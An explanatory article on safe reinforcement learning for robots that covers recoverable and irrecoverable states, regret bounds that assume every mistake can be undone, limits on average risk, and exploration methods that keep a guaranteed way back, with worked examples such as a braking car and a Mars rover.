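# Recoverability in safe robot learning: when collisions are survivable and what safety guarantees assume

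## What does it mean for a robot to recover from a failure?

Safe robot learning, a field between control engineering and machine learning, studies robots that improve by trial and error, such as a walking machine that tries out gaits, a drone that practises landing or a car whose software adjusts to the road. A robot's errors can break it, damage property or hurt people. Researchers therefore look for guarantees, meaning proofs that a learning robot will avoid certain kinds of failure, either always or with a stated probability. In their review *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out that such a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. For example, a proof that assumes a car can always brake in time applies only to cars that meet that assumption.

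Many of these proofs assume some form of recoverability, which can mean at least three things: the robot can still avoid the failure, the robot and whatever it runs into survive the failure, or the robot can later make up for the losses the failure caused. A robot can have any of these without the others, so a guarantee that relies on one may not hold when only another is true.

### A robot that learns by trial

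Reinforcement learning is the usual mathematical description of learning by trial. At each moment the robot is in a state, which for a car might consist of its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. It takes an action, such as pressing the brake, which leads to a new state and a reward, a number that the designer defines to be high when the task goes well. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. Most methods discount this total, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a little below 1.

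A Markov decision process (MDP) holds all of this together. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. (Control engineers describe the same thing in other words. As Brunke and colleagues note, a policy is a controller, an action is an input, and engineers minimise a cost where machine learning researchers maximise a reward.)

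A robot practices in episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task. Between episodes the robot has to be returned to a starting state, which is called a reset. A reset takes no effort in a simulator, but in a laboratory a student may have to stand the robot up again.

A robot whose training episodes end when it falls never reaches the states that follow a fall, so it can't learn what to do in them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, trained simulated robots to hop, run and walk, and ended the episode when a robot fell. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, wanted a humanoid to get up after hitting the ground, so they let episodes continue through collisions and ended them only when the joints or the body moved too fast.

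### Recoverable, irrecoverable, violated

The designer first decides which events count as safety violations, such as contact with a wall or a fall. Listing them is usually easy because it takes no knowledge of how the robot moves. It is harder to identify the states that Thomas and colleagues call irrecoverable, which are not themselves violations but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. All other non-violating states are recoverable, meaning that at least one sequence of actions from each avoids a violation.

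For example, a car that can speed up and brake but not steer is travelling along a straight road at 6 m/s (about 13 mph). Its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so 36/8, or 4.5 m. If there is a wall 5 m ahead, the car is in a recoverable state because it can stop half a metre before the wall.

Now suppose the half-trained policy holds the speed for another 0.2 seconds. The car covers 1.2 m, leaving 3.8 m. It has not hit anything yet, but no action can now prevent a collision. Full braking still makes the impact less severe. The square of the speed at the wall is 36 − 2 × 4 × 3.8 = 5.6, so the car hits at about 2.4 m/s, with about 16 percent of the energy it would have had without braking. The state became irrecoverable about 0.08 seconds into the delay, when the car had used up its spare half metre,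 though nothing visibly changed at that moment.

Motion planning, the computation of paths for robots, has its own term for this, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* defines it as a state from which a collision with a fixed or moving obstacle eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, LaValle (2020) shows how the region made up of these states grows with the square of speed. For a car at rest, the region is no larger than the obstacles, but at 12 m/s the car above would need 18 m of clear road. The region's shape is more complicated in more than one dimension. A car can swerve round a small obstacle, but a small aeroplane that has flown into a cave, or cannot avoid entering one, may already be unable to avoid a collision. LaValle saw no practical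 way to determine accurately whether a given state lies inside the region.

A car that never exceeds 6 m/s has to look 1.5 seconds ahead, the time it needs to stop from that speed. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within some fixed time. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption. In that paper, the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step without a violation, and the episode ends at the first violation. With γ = 0.99, the best achievable discounted sum from a recoverable state is 1/(1 − γ), or 100. From a violated state it is 0. If a violation must come within *k* steps, the sum is at most (1 − γ^*k*)/(1 − γ), so the limit on *k* keeps the value of an irrecoverable state below 100. The car with 3.8 m left can delay contact by at most 0.9 seconds, which at ten steps a second makes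 *k* = 10 and gives a value below 10, low enough for even a crude estimate to distinguish from 100.

But if the violation is certain and a thousand steps away, the value is 99.996, which no learned estimate will reliably distinguish from the value of a safe state. Tan and colleagues expect the limit to hold for systems with reasonably strong actuators and sensibly chosen violations. That seems right for brakes and falls. It seems less likely to hold for a drone over the sea that has flown just too far to return on its remaining battery, and may have twenty minutes of uneventful flight left.

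Researchers differ on whether an irrecoverable state can be called safe. Thomas and colleagues call it unsafe. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call every state safe that isn't already a violation. That includes a robot that has stumbled too far to catch itself but isn't yet on the ground, and a car that is sliding down a slope too steep for its engine. They distinguish instead between viable and unviable states, and remark that the literature uses "safe" inconsistently. Their "viable" is close to "recoverable" as used here, but it allows for chance. A state is viable if some policy can keep the robot out of violation for a set number of steps with high probability. They make no claim about an infinite future because the random disturbances in their model have no upper bound.

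A more consequential difference is which controller has to perform the recovery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) counts a state as recoverable if one particular backup policy can, with high probability, bring the system back to a set of states where it can remain, without a violation on the way. If the car's backup controller brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs 6 m to stop. At 5 m from the wall, the car can therefore be recoverable by the general definition even though this controller could not stop it in time. The narrower test excludes some states from which a better controller could recover, but an engineer can check it, since simulating one controller is feasible and trying every sequence of actions is not. Shields, which replace a learner's action when the backup controller could not rescue the robot afterwards, depend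 on this narrower definition.

Nobody can calculate the boundary for a humanoid robot, so engineers estimate it. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) disturbed a simulated walking robot in 81,920 runs and trained a small neural network to recognise falls that the robot could no longer prevent. They labelled the training data by time. In a run that ends on the ground at time *T*, they count everything up to two thirds of *T* as safe and the last 100 milliseconds as falling, and they leave the stretch between out of training. On the definition above, the passage from imbalance to inevitable fall is sharp, since a sequence of actions that would save the robot either exists or doesn't. They describe the passage as gradual, but only an observer's ability to tell whether such a sequence exists and the controller's chance of finding it change gradually. The labels also come from runs in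 which one particular walking controller fell over. The network has therefore learned to recognise when that controller is about to fall, which is useful but doesn't prove that nothing could have kept the robot up.

### Avoiding the failure, surviving it, making up for it

The car with 3.8 m left can no longer avoid the wall, but it may survive the collision, depending on its bumper and what it hits. A collision is survivable if the robot can go on working afterwards and nothing and no one it hit is seriously harmed. At 2.4 m/s, hitting a concrete wall is probably survivable, but hitting a toddler may not be. Whether the car can make up the loss depends on what happens afterwards. If it can back away and carry on, the accident has delayed it by a minute.

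A similar case occurred in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, when a driverless taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school. According to the operator's own account, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to under 6 mph (2.7 m/s) before contact and stayed at the scene until police released it. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, reported that, by Waymo's account, the child had minor injuries, and that responders released the child after an examination. On that evidence, the collision was survivable for both parties. Waymo also says that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This estimate concerns the collision's severity and does not show whether the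 car could have avoided it.

Unlike the wall in the example, a child can move. The car's state can become irrecoverable because someone steps into the road, even if the car keeps doing the same thing, so the margin has to be there beforehand. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to the opening record, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency intends to examine whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, and what it did after the impact. The first question is about avoidance, so it can't be settled by showing that the impact was gentle.

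Three simple cases show how far apart the assumptions can lie.

A drone clips a branch and lands upside down in long grass. Nothing is broken and nobody is hurt, so the collision was survivable. But its rotors now push it into the ground, so it can't take off. An owner standing nearby could walk over and reset it, but if the drone was surveying a forest alone, it would be lost.

A definition of survival that considers only the robot misses harm to others. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, breaks the person's leg and drives on undamaged. By evening it has made up the minute it lost, so its total reward shows no loss unless the designer included injuries in the reward. Even then, enough later reward would cancel the penalty, although the leg would still be broken. The Los Angeles Times describes a real case from late 2025, in which a Waymo taxi in San Francisco pulled away and killed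 a cat that had been under the stopped car for several seconds.

A rover can roll slowly down a soft slope into a crater and be unable to climb out, even though it hits nothing, stays upright and has working instruments. No event on the designer's list of failures has occurred, so a proof that the rover never enters an irrecoverable state would still be correct, although the mission is over. LaValle gives the similar example of a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. The car can avoid a collision by standing still, so it is outside the region of inevitable collision, and LaValle says it is more like being trapped. Some proofs in learning theory avoid this problem by assuming ergodicity, meaning that the robot can get from every state to every other, which rules out craters it can't leave.

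Violations and irreversible states are easy to confuse because a similar penalty can guard against either. Thomas and colleagues treat a violation as a state that the robot never leaves and that carries a fixed penalty at every step from then on, and they prove how large the penalty must be for the best policy to avoid violations. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), on robots that learn with little human supervision, gives each step into an irreversible state a reward lower than any ordinary one. But the penalty on violations would not stop the rover from rolling into the crater, and the car could bump into the wall any number of times under the penalty on irreversible states, provided that it could always back away.

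### Recovery before the failure and after it

Researchers also use "recovery" for actions taken at different times. In *Recovery RL* (2020), the robot has one policy for its task and another for recovery. When the task policy picks an action with too high an estimated risk of violating a constraint, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead. This happens before anything has gone wrong, as when the car brakes at 5 m. For Xu and colleagues, recovery means standing up again after a fall. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) uses the word for both softening the fall and getting up after the impact.

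A claim that a robot "recovers in 95 percent of cases" is hard to interpret unless it defines recovery. Those could be cases where the robot avoided a failure, as in *Recovery RL*, or cases where it stood back up after falling.

From here on, "recoverable" and "irrecoverable" describe states before any violation. A backup controller is a trusted controller that takes over before a violation and brings the robot to a safe condition. The recovery policy in *Recovery RL* acts as a backup controller in this sense, but because it is learned, it can be trusted only as far as its training justifies. A recovery behaviour is what a robot does after a failure to get back to normal operation, such as stopping, backing away and turning. There is a short interval between the two when the robot can no longer avoid the failure but can still control how severe it will be. Braking from 3.8 m happens in this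 interval, as does the protective fall of Meng and colleagues, whose humanoid hit the ground with peak contact forces 68.3 percent lower than in an unprotected fall.

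## Which guarantees assume that every mistake can be made up for?

When a robot bumps into a wall, backs away and carries on, it loses a minute. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that every mistake is like this, so the learner gives up some reward, learns something and continues. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (Tuynman and Ortner, 2022) states this assumption unusually plainly: "it is always possible to recover when taking a wrong action once".

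A guarantee that assumes every mistake can be made up for covers only whether the robot can recover what it has lost. It does not limit violations along the way, and it assumes that the robot survives them.

### Regret and the diameter

Theorists usually judge such a learner by its regret. If the best policy earns an average reward of *g* per step, the learner's regret after *T* steps is *gT* minus the total reward the learner has earned. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed *T*, so a bound above *T* is worthless. A bound that grows like √*T* is useful because the loss per step shrinks as *T* grows. For example, a regret of 1,000 after a million steps is a loss of one thousandth per step.

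How serious a mistake is depends on how long the learner needs to get back from the state it leads to. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) measures this with the diameter, *D*. For every ordered pair of states, the fastest policy for getting from the first to the second needs some average number of steps, and *D* is the largest of these averages. In symbols, *D* = max<sub>*s* ≠ *s′*</sub> min<sub>π</sub> E[*T*(*s′* | π, *s*)], where *T*(*s′* | π, *s*) is the step at which a robot that starts in *s* and follows π first reaches *s′*.

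Their algorithm, UCRL2, learns by optimism. It counts what each action has led to in each state and works out which MDPs are still statistically plausible given those counts. From these it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. When the robot has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, the algorithm computes a new policy. If the optimistic guess was right, the robot does well, and if it was wrong, the new data correct it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after *T* steps is at most

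34 · *D* · *S* · √(*A* · *T* · log(*T*/δ)),

where *S* is the number of states and *A* the number of actions. *D* appears because a bad guess can take the robot to a poor region from which it needs up to *D* steps to return. A cleverer algorithm could not remove this dependence. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(*DSAT*), provided that *S*, *A*, *D* and *T* are large enough.

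For a rover whose world has 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, with δ set to 0.05, the bound first drops below *T* after about 4.7 billion steps, or 15 years at ten steps a second. This is a worst-case bound, and UCRL2 may learn a particular world far sooner. But even when the rover can undo every mistake, the theorem's guarantee is informative only over very long runs.

If one of the 20 states is a crater that the rover can't leave, the expected travel time from the crater floor to the landing site is infinite under every policy. *D* is a maximum, so it is infinite too, however close together the other 19 states are, and the theorem guarantees only that the regret is less than infinity. The actual loss may be close to the worst possible. If the rover rolls in at step 100 of a million and earns nothing afterwards, its regret grows by the full *g* at every remaining step. Optimism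 also makes the fall more likely, because UCRL2 assigns the highest possible reward to places the rover has never visited.

Theorists call an MDP with a finite diameter communicating. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use the word ergodicity for essentially the same condition, and gloss it as a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". (Jaksch and colleagues reserve "ergodic" for the stricter case in which every policy, however foolish, visits every state sooner or later.)

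A learner doesn't strictly need a finite diameter. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) describe a world with two states, where the poorer state gives a reward of 1 − α per step and the better one gives 1. From the poorer state the learner can try to cross, succeeding with probability ε at each attempt, and it can never cross back. *D* is therefore infinite, but the learner has no reason to return. Starting in the poorer state reduces total reward by at most α/ε, which is 10 units for α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Their regret bound replaces *D* with the span, the largest difference in total reward that the choice of starting state can make. This allows for one-way moves to better states, as when a rover drives off its landing platform and can't climb back on, but not for one-way moves to worse states, as when it gets stuck in a crater. Bartlett and Tewari remark that regret guarantees are impossible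 for MDPs in general, because the learner might be in a state from which it can't reach the best rewards.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives a guarantee that holds even when the designer's list of states includes some that the robot can never reach. Such states are common. One example is a car at the far left end of a track that is already moving right at full speed. They also make *D* infinite, and under UCRL2 the robot keeps trying to get to them. The paper's algorithm instead treats a move to an unvisited state as impossible once the robot has tried the relevant action often enough without seeing that move. For the 20-state rover after 8 million steps, "often enough" is about 316 tries. But the theorem still requires that the robot can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach,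 so it doesn't apply if the rover can enter a crater and not leave.

More recent work relies on similar conditions. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) studies the same class of MDPs as Bartlett and Tewari. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) assumes that each policy settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. This assumption fails if the rover could stay forever on the plain or in the crater, depending on where it starts.

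### Less visible forms of the same assumption

The diameter doesn't appear in many proofs because they divide learning into episodes. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the rover falls into the crater at step 300, it loses at most 700 steps' worth of reward before it returns to the start. Mathematically, a reset is an extra transition from every state to the starting state, and Fruit and colleagues note that problems with resets satisfy their condition automatically. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists periodic resets among the ways of assuming that all errors are recoverable.

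A simulator can return the robot to its starting state. In a laboratory, this requires someone to lift the robot out, and the robot must be intact or there must be a spare. The theorem therefore needs the robot to survive, or a budget for replacements, as well as a way back. A reset also restores only the robot, so if it has broken someone's leg, the leg is still broken when the next episode starts.

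Discounting can have a similar effect. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the rover's total discounted future reward is at most 100, so losing all of it counts for no more than losing 100 steps of good work. Jaksch and colleagues observe that only a finite number of steps matters under a discount, which makes the problem resemble trials of fixed length from a fixed start.

The assumption is hardest to spot when it is part of the definition of regret. Jaksch and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy run separately from the start. Some other authors compare the two only on the states that the learner visits. Under that second definition, once the rover is in the crater, its regret is zero at every step, because the best policy would also earn nothing from the crater floor. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner that has ruined everything counts as a success on this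 measure. The measure still shows whether the robot is making the best of its present situation, but it isn't evidence that the robot avoided irrecoverable mistakes.

### Limits on an average

A constrained MDP lets the designer control harm more directly. The designer assigns a cost to unwelcome events, separate from the reward, and seeks the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit. When the MDP is known, linear programming solves this problem efficiently, which helps explain the appeal of constrained MDPs.

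Suppose a delivery robot is limited to an expected 0.1 collisions per day. One collision every ten days satisfies the limit, and so do ten collisions on one day in a hundred and none on the other 99. If the designer weights collisions by severity, with 1 for a bump and 100 for an injury, then a limit of 1 per day allows either a daily bump or an injury every hundred days. Only a limit of zero rules collisions out, and a robot subject to random disturbances may have no policy that meets it.

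*Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) shows the same looseness with a coin-toss example. On heads, the robot takes a path with collision probability 1.5ε, and on tails, a path with probability 0.5ε. The average is ε, so the policy satisfies a limit of ε even though the robot takes a path that exceeds it half the time.

When the limit applies to a long-run average, as in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), the effect of a fatal crash depends on how the designer counts it. If the crash counts as 1 at the moment of impact and 0 afterwards, it adds 1/*T* to the average over *T* steps, which vanishes as *T* grows. If every step on which the robot lies wrecked counts as 1, the average climbs towards 1.

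Rewards disappear from averages in the same way. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that came close to the best long-run average across 100 test MDPs. On one of them it collected a mean reward of about −1,380 before it settled down, because it took the quickest route to its destination whatever the route cost. Over a million steps that is about −0.0014 per step. For a robot that breaks at −500 there would be no million steps. (Extended versions of the algorithm in the same paper did much better on such losses.)

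The research on learning under such constraints that Plaut and colleagues survey also assumes that the learner either knows in advance exactly which actions are catastrophic, or starts with a fully safe policy and gets periodic resets.

Conformal decision theory limits an average without any model of the probabilities. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the robot a dial, λ, that runs from cautious to aggressive. At each step *t* the robot acts at the current setting and then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. The designer picks a target ε for the average loss and a step size η, and the robot updates the dial by

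λ(*t* + 1) = λ(*t*) + η(ε − ℓ(*t*)).

If ε = 0.01, η = 0.1 and a collision counts as a loss of 1, each collision turns the dial down by 0.099 and each step without one turns it up by 0.001. The dial is therefore back where it was after 99 steps without a collision. The rule is not designed to eliminate collisions, because it keeps moving the robot towards more aggressive settings as long as none occur.

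The proof is short. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss after *t* steps equals ε + (λ(1) − λ(*t* + 1))/(η*t*). It can exceed ε by much only if the dial has gone very far down. Lekeufack and colleagues rule that out with a condition they call "eventually safe": there must be a cautious setting *L* and a number of steps *K* such that, if the dial stays at or below *L* for *K* steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than ε. It follows that

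average loss after *t* steps ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − *L*)/η + *K*)/*t*.

Over 10,000 decisions, an average loss of 1 percent permits about 100 collisions. With λ(1) − *L* = 1, η = 0.1 and *K* = 5, the extra term permits another 15. If these are bumps against a padded wall, the guarantee is useful. But if the first collision wrecks the robot at decision 300, its average loss is then 1/300, or 0.33 percent, which is within the bound. The final average is 0.01 percent if the designer enters zeros for the remaining decisions, because a wrecked robot can't collide again, and 97 percent if the designer enters ones. The 97 percent doesn't contradict the theorem, because no setting of the dial can repair the robot and so the theorem's condition has failed.

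The guarantee from Lekeufack and colleagues assumes recoverability through its condition that caution lowers the loss within *K* steps. They describe it as a guarantee "without any assumptions on the world model whatsoever", which is fair as far as predictions go, since the predictions can be arbitrarily bad and the data can even come from an adversary. But whether the condition holds depends on the robot and its surroundings, and they acknowledge that establishing it takes knowledge of the application. Standing still isn't always enough, since pedestrians in their tests sometimes walked into a robot that one of the comparison methods had stopped.

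Those tests placed a simulated robot among pedestrians from a video recording, and the robot had to keep an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. At the controller's lowest reported step size, 50, the robot averaged 3.3 m but collided with someone. Because that person was a recording, the robot could continue, and it reached its goal after 20 seconds. The robot did not collide at step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000, so a well-chosen setting did work in this scene. However, all four runs met the target for average distance, including the one with the collision.

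### Small risks over many trips

A risk that looks small as a per-trip average can also become large over many trips. Suppose a robot has a 0.1 percent chance of a collision on each trip, and the trips are independent. The chance of at least one collision passes 50 percent at trip 693 and reaches about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000) by trip 1,000. Keeping that chance to 1 percent over 1,000 trips would require a risk of about one in 100,000 per trip.

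The expected number of collisions, one per 1,000 trips, is the figure that matters if the robot can survive them. If the first collision is final, the 63 percent matters more, because it is the chance of losing the robot. The 63 percent also assumes that collisions are independent. When a single faulty sensor causes most of them, they tend to cluster, and the chance of having none is higher than 37 percent for the same expected number.

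Axelrod and colleagues show that a robot can check every plan against a strict limit on collision probability before carrying it out and still exceed that limit overall. In their example the limit is 0.3, and the robot picks a path past several obstacles that meets it, with most of the risk at the first obstacle. Once the robot is past that obstacle, little of the planned risk remains, so it switches to a different path whose collision probability, given the new information, is again just under 0.3. The robot is always following a path that met the limit, but its chance of getting through both stretches is about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so its chance of a collision is about 0.51.

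The risk limit is meant to cover the whole run, so the risk taken at the first obstacle still counts after the robot has passed it safely. Considering only the next decision, the robot seems to have no reason to be more cautious than one starting from the same spot. But a fleet of robots that ignored past risk when replanning would crash on half of its runs. Axelrod and colleagues therefore make the robot add the risk it has already taken to the risk still ahead, and keep the sum below the limit at all times. In the example, the first obstacle has used up most of the 0.3, so the robot has to stay on its original path. This guarantee limits the chance of any collision, so it doesn't require the robot to recover from one. It does require a correct model of where the obstacles might be. Under a lifetime limit, a robot that works indefinitely also has to make its trips safer and safer, or stop.

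### How far the assumptions can be defended

These assumptions hold in a simulator, where every reset works, nobody gets hurt, and the rover can fall into the crater ten thousand times. But regret counts the reward a learner gives up while it is learning, and hardly anyone minds losing reward in a simulator. Jaksch and colleagues stress that they are interested in performance during learning, which matters most when the robot learns in the real world, where a finite diameter is hardest to be sure of. Low regret does also show that the learner has found a good policy, so the bounds are still useful in simulation. Plaut and colleagues add that sufficiently general systems will meet unfamiliar situations after they leave the laboratory, however forgiving their training was.

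The assumptions can hold on a real floor too, especially for slow robots, which stop in a short distance and don't hit hard. A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat on one level can get from any corner to any other, and bumping into the skirting board does no harm. A limit on the average failure rate also suits some jobs. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated an arm that picks items off a conveyor belt, and their controller kept the average rate of failed grasps within a target of 5 percent. A failed grasp affects only one item, and the arm can go on to the next. But a single open staircase makes the diameter of the vacuum cleaner's state space infinite, however slowly it moves, because it can't climb back up after a fall. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They give the example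 of a robot helicopter, which can't recover on its own after a crash.

Theoretical guarantees do need some assumption of this kind. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) treats a restriction on how states connect as necessary for any non-trivial regret bound, and Plaut and colleagues use a two-action example to show why no learner can be sure of doing well without further assumptions. But the assumption need not be ergodicity. A designer can instead supply a policy already known to be safe, or a person for the robot to ask. Ergodicity's usefulness in a proof also doesn't make it more likely to hold in a particular building, where a robot might fall down the stairs and be unable to recover.

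## How can a robot explore and still be sure of a way back?

Several methods of safe exploration drop the assumption of ergodicity and instead allow the robot to go only where it has a way back. A robot vacuum that can't climb stairs, for example, can still work in a flat that has them if it stays away from the edge. But a robot explores because it doesn't know the terrain, so it has to judge whether it can get back before it has seen much of that terrain.

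### The δ-safe policy

Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that someone recalls the robot at a random moment. The robot has a belief, which is a probability for each MDP that might be the true one. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

P(the robot gets back to its home state from wherever it is at time *T*) ≥ δ,

where *T* is the moment of recall. The probability covers which MDP is the true one, where the exploration policy has taken the robot by time *T*, and what happens on the way back. At each step the chance of recall is 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.999 the recall comes after 1,000 steps on average. (Here δ is a probability of success. In the regret bounds of the previous section, and in the later work below, it is a probability of failure.)

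Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies. Listing the safe states and keeping the robot inside them is therefore not enough. Suppose a rover can cross a rock bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing at each crossing. A policy that crosses once and returns succeeds with probability 0.99², or about 98 percent. A policy that makes 50 round trips succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Both policies use the same bridge and the same crossing action, so neither the bridge nor the action can be labelled safe or unsafe.

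The return policy also has to be the same for all the MDPs that the robot considers possible. Suppose a valley has two exits, one that leads home and one that ends in deep sand, and the rover can't tell which is which. Each version of the valley has a policy that gets the rover home, so the valley would count as perfectly safe if we only checked that a way back exists. But the rover has to pick an exit, and its chance of getting home is one half.

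The robot also can't rely on a plan made with the average of the possible MDPs. Suppose the only way home is up a slope, and there is a 0.9 probability that the rover can always climb it and a 0.1 probability that it never can. In the average MDP, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually. Its real chance is only 0.9, because if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

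Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The proof turns 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a route home. The route passes a series of junctions with three gates each. Each gate is open only if some yes-or-no fact about the world is true (or, for some gates, false), and the same facts govern gates at several junctions. The robot has a chance of getting home exactly when some combination of facts opens at least one gate at every junction, and deciding whether such a combination exists means solving 3SAT.

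Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check. They plan with the average MDP but subtract a penalty for uncertainty at every step. For the slope above, the penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 per attempt. If *v* is the penalised chance of getting home, then *v* = −0.18 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *v*, because a failed attempt leaves the rover where it was. This gives *v* = 0.8. The true chance is 0.9, so the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two, and Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor in their terrain experiments. A robot under this rule rejects some trips that are safe enough, but any policy it accepts is δ-safe under its belief.

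The calculation has two steps. The first finds the best return policy and the value *v*(*s*) for every state *s*, which is an ordinary MDP problem. The second finds the policy that explores most, subject to

E[Σ γ^*t* · ((1 − γ) · *v*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>) − γ · penalty<sub>*t*</sub>)] ≥ δ,

which is a constrained MDP that linear programming can solve. The robot takes one action, looks around, updates its belief and repeats both steps.

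They tested this on a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter places it couldn't leave. It had 15,000 steps and was scored on how much it reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the heights.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
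| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. A rover that used the average MDP without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, although its nominal safety level was 0.98. Because these results come from a single map, they can't show how often a rover at δ = 0.70 would be lost. They do show that a cautious rover can explore more than one that gets stuck early.

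The definition requires only that the robot can get home, so a delivery robot that knocks someone over and then returns to its depot still meets it. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that a designer can add other constraints, such as a limit on the chance of leaving a chosen set of states, but someone has to know that set beforehand.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) treat whether a place is dangerous and whether the robot can get out of it as separate questions. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, a function *r*(*s*) measures how safe each state *s* is, and the robot must never visit a state where *r* is below a threshold *h*. The robot doesn't know *r* in advance, but it can take noisy measurements of it.

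The robot predicts *r* in places it hasn't visited using a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby states tend to have similar values. The model gives each state a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near past measurements and large far from them. The robot assumes the true value lies between μ − √β · σ and μ + √β · σ, where a larger β means more caution. SafeMDP also assumes that *r* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, so a good value in one place guarantees tolerable values close by.

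A new state must then pass three tests. It must be safe, meaning the guaranteed value of *r* is at least *h*. It must be reachable in one move from an accepted state. And it must be returnable, meaning the robot can get back from it to an accepted state through safe states, however many moves that takes.

Suppose five cells lie in a row. Cells 1 to 3 are on a plain, and cells 4 and 5 are the floor of a crater. The rover can drop from cell 3 to cell 4 but can't climb back, and otherwise it moves freely between neighbours. Let *r* be the firmness of the ground on a scale from 0 to 1, with *h* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.1 per cell. The rover has accepted cells 1 and 2. At cell 2 the model gives a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so with β = 4 the firmness there is at least 0.85. The firmness is therefore at least 0.75 at cell 3, 0.65 at cell 4 and 0.55 at cell 5. The whole row is firm enough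 to stand on.

In the first round, cell 3 is also reachable and returnable, so the rover accepts it. In the second, cell 4 is reachable but leads only to cell 5, and neither cell has a route back to the plain. The rover therefore rejects cell 4 and never gets to cell 5. Without the third test, it would have driven into the crater and been stuck there on firm ground, without violating the safety constraint. If a ramp led from cell 5 up to cell 1, the crater floor would be returnable in two moves, and the rover would accept it even though it couldn't climb back the way it came.

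Within the accepted set, the robot looks for states where a good measurement would let it accept more states. It picks the most uncertain of these and takes the shortest safe path there. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never visits an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has found every state it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy. Separating the two questions also reduces the computation, since SafeMDP doesn't have to solve a large linear program at every step.

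Turchetta and colleagues also tested SafeMDP on a 120 m by 70 m piece of the same region of Mars, this time with a rover that can climb 30 degrees. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and kept out of a crater in the corner. Without the return condition, the rover never attempted a steep climb, but it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target and hardly explored. With the return condition but no safety constraint, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A fourth version kept both conditions but didn't favour measurements that would enlarge the accepted set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

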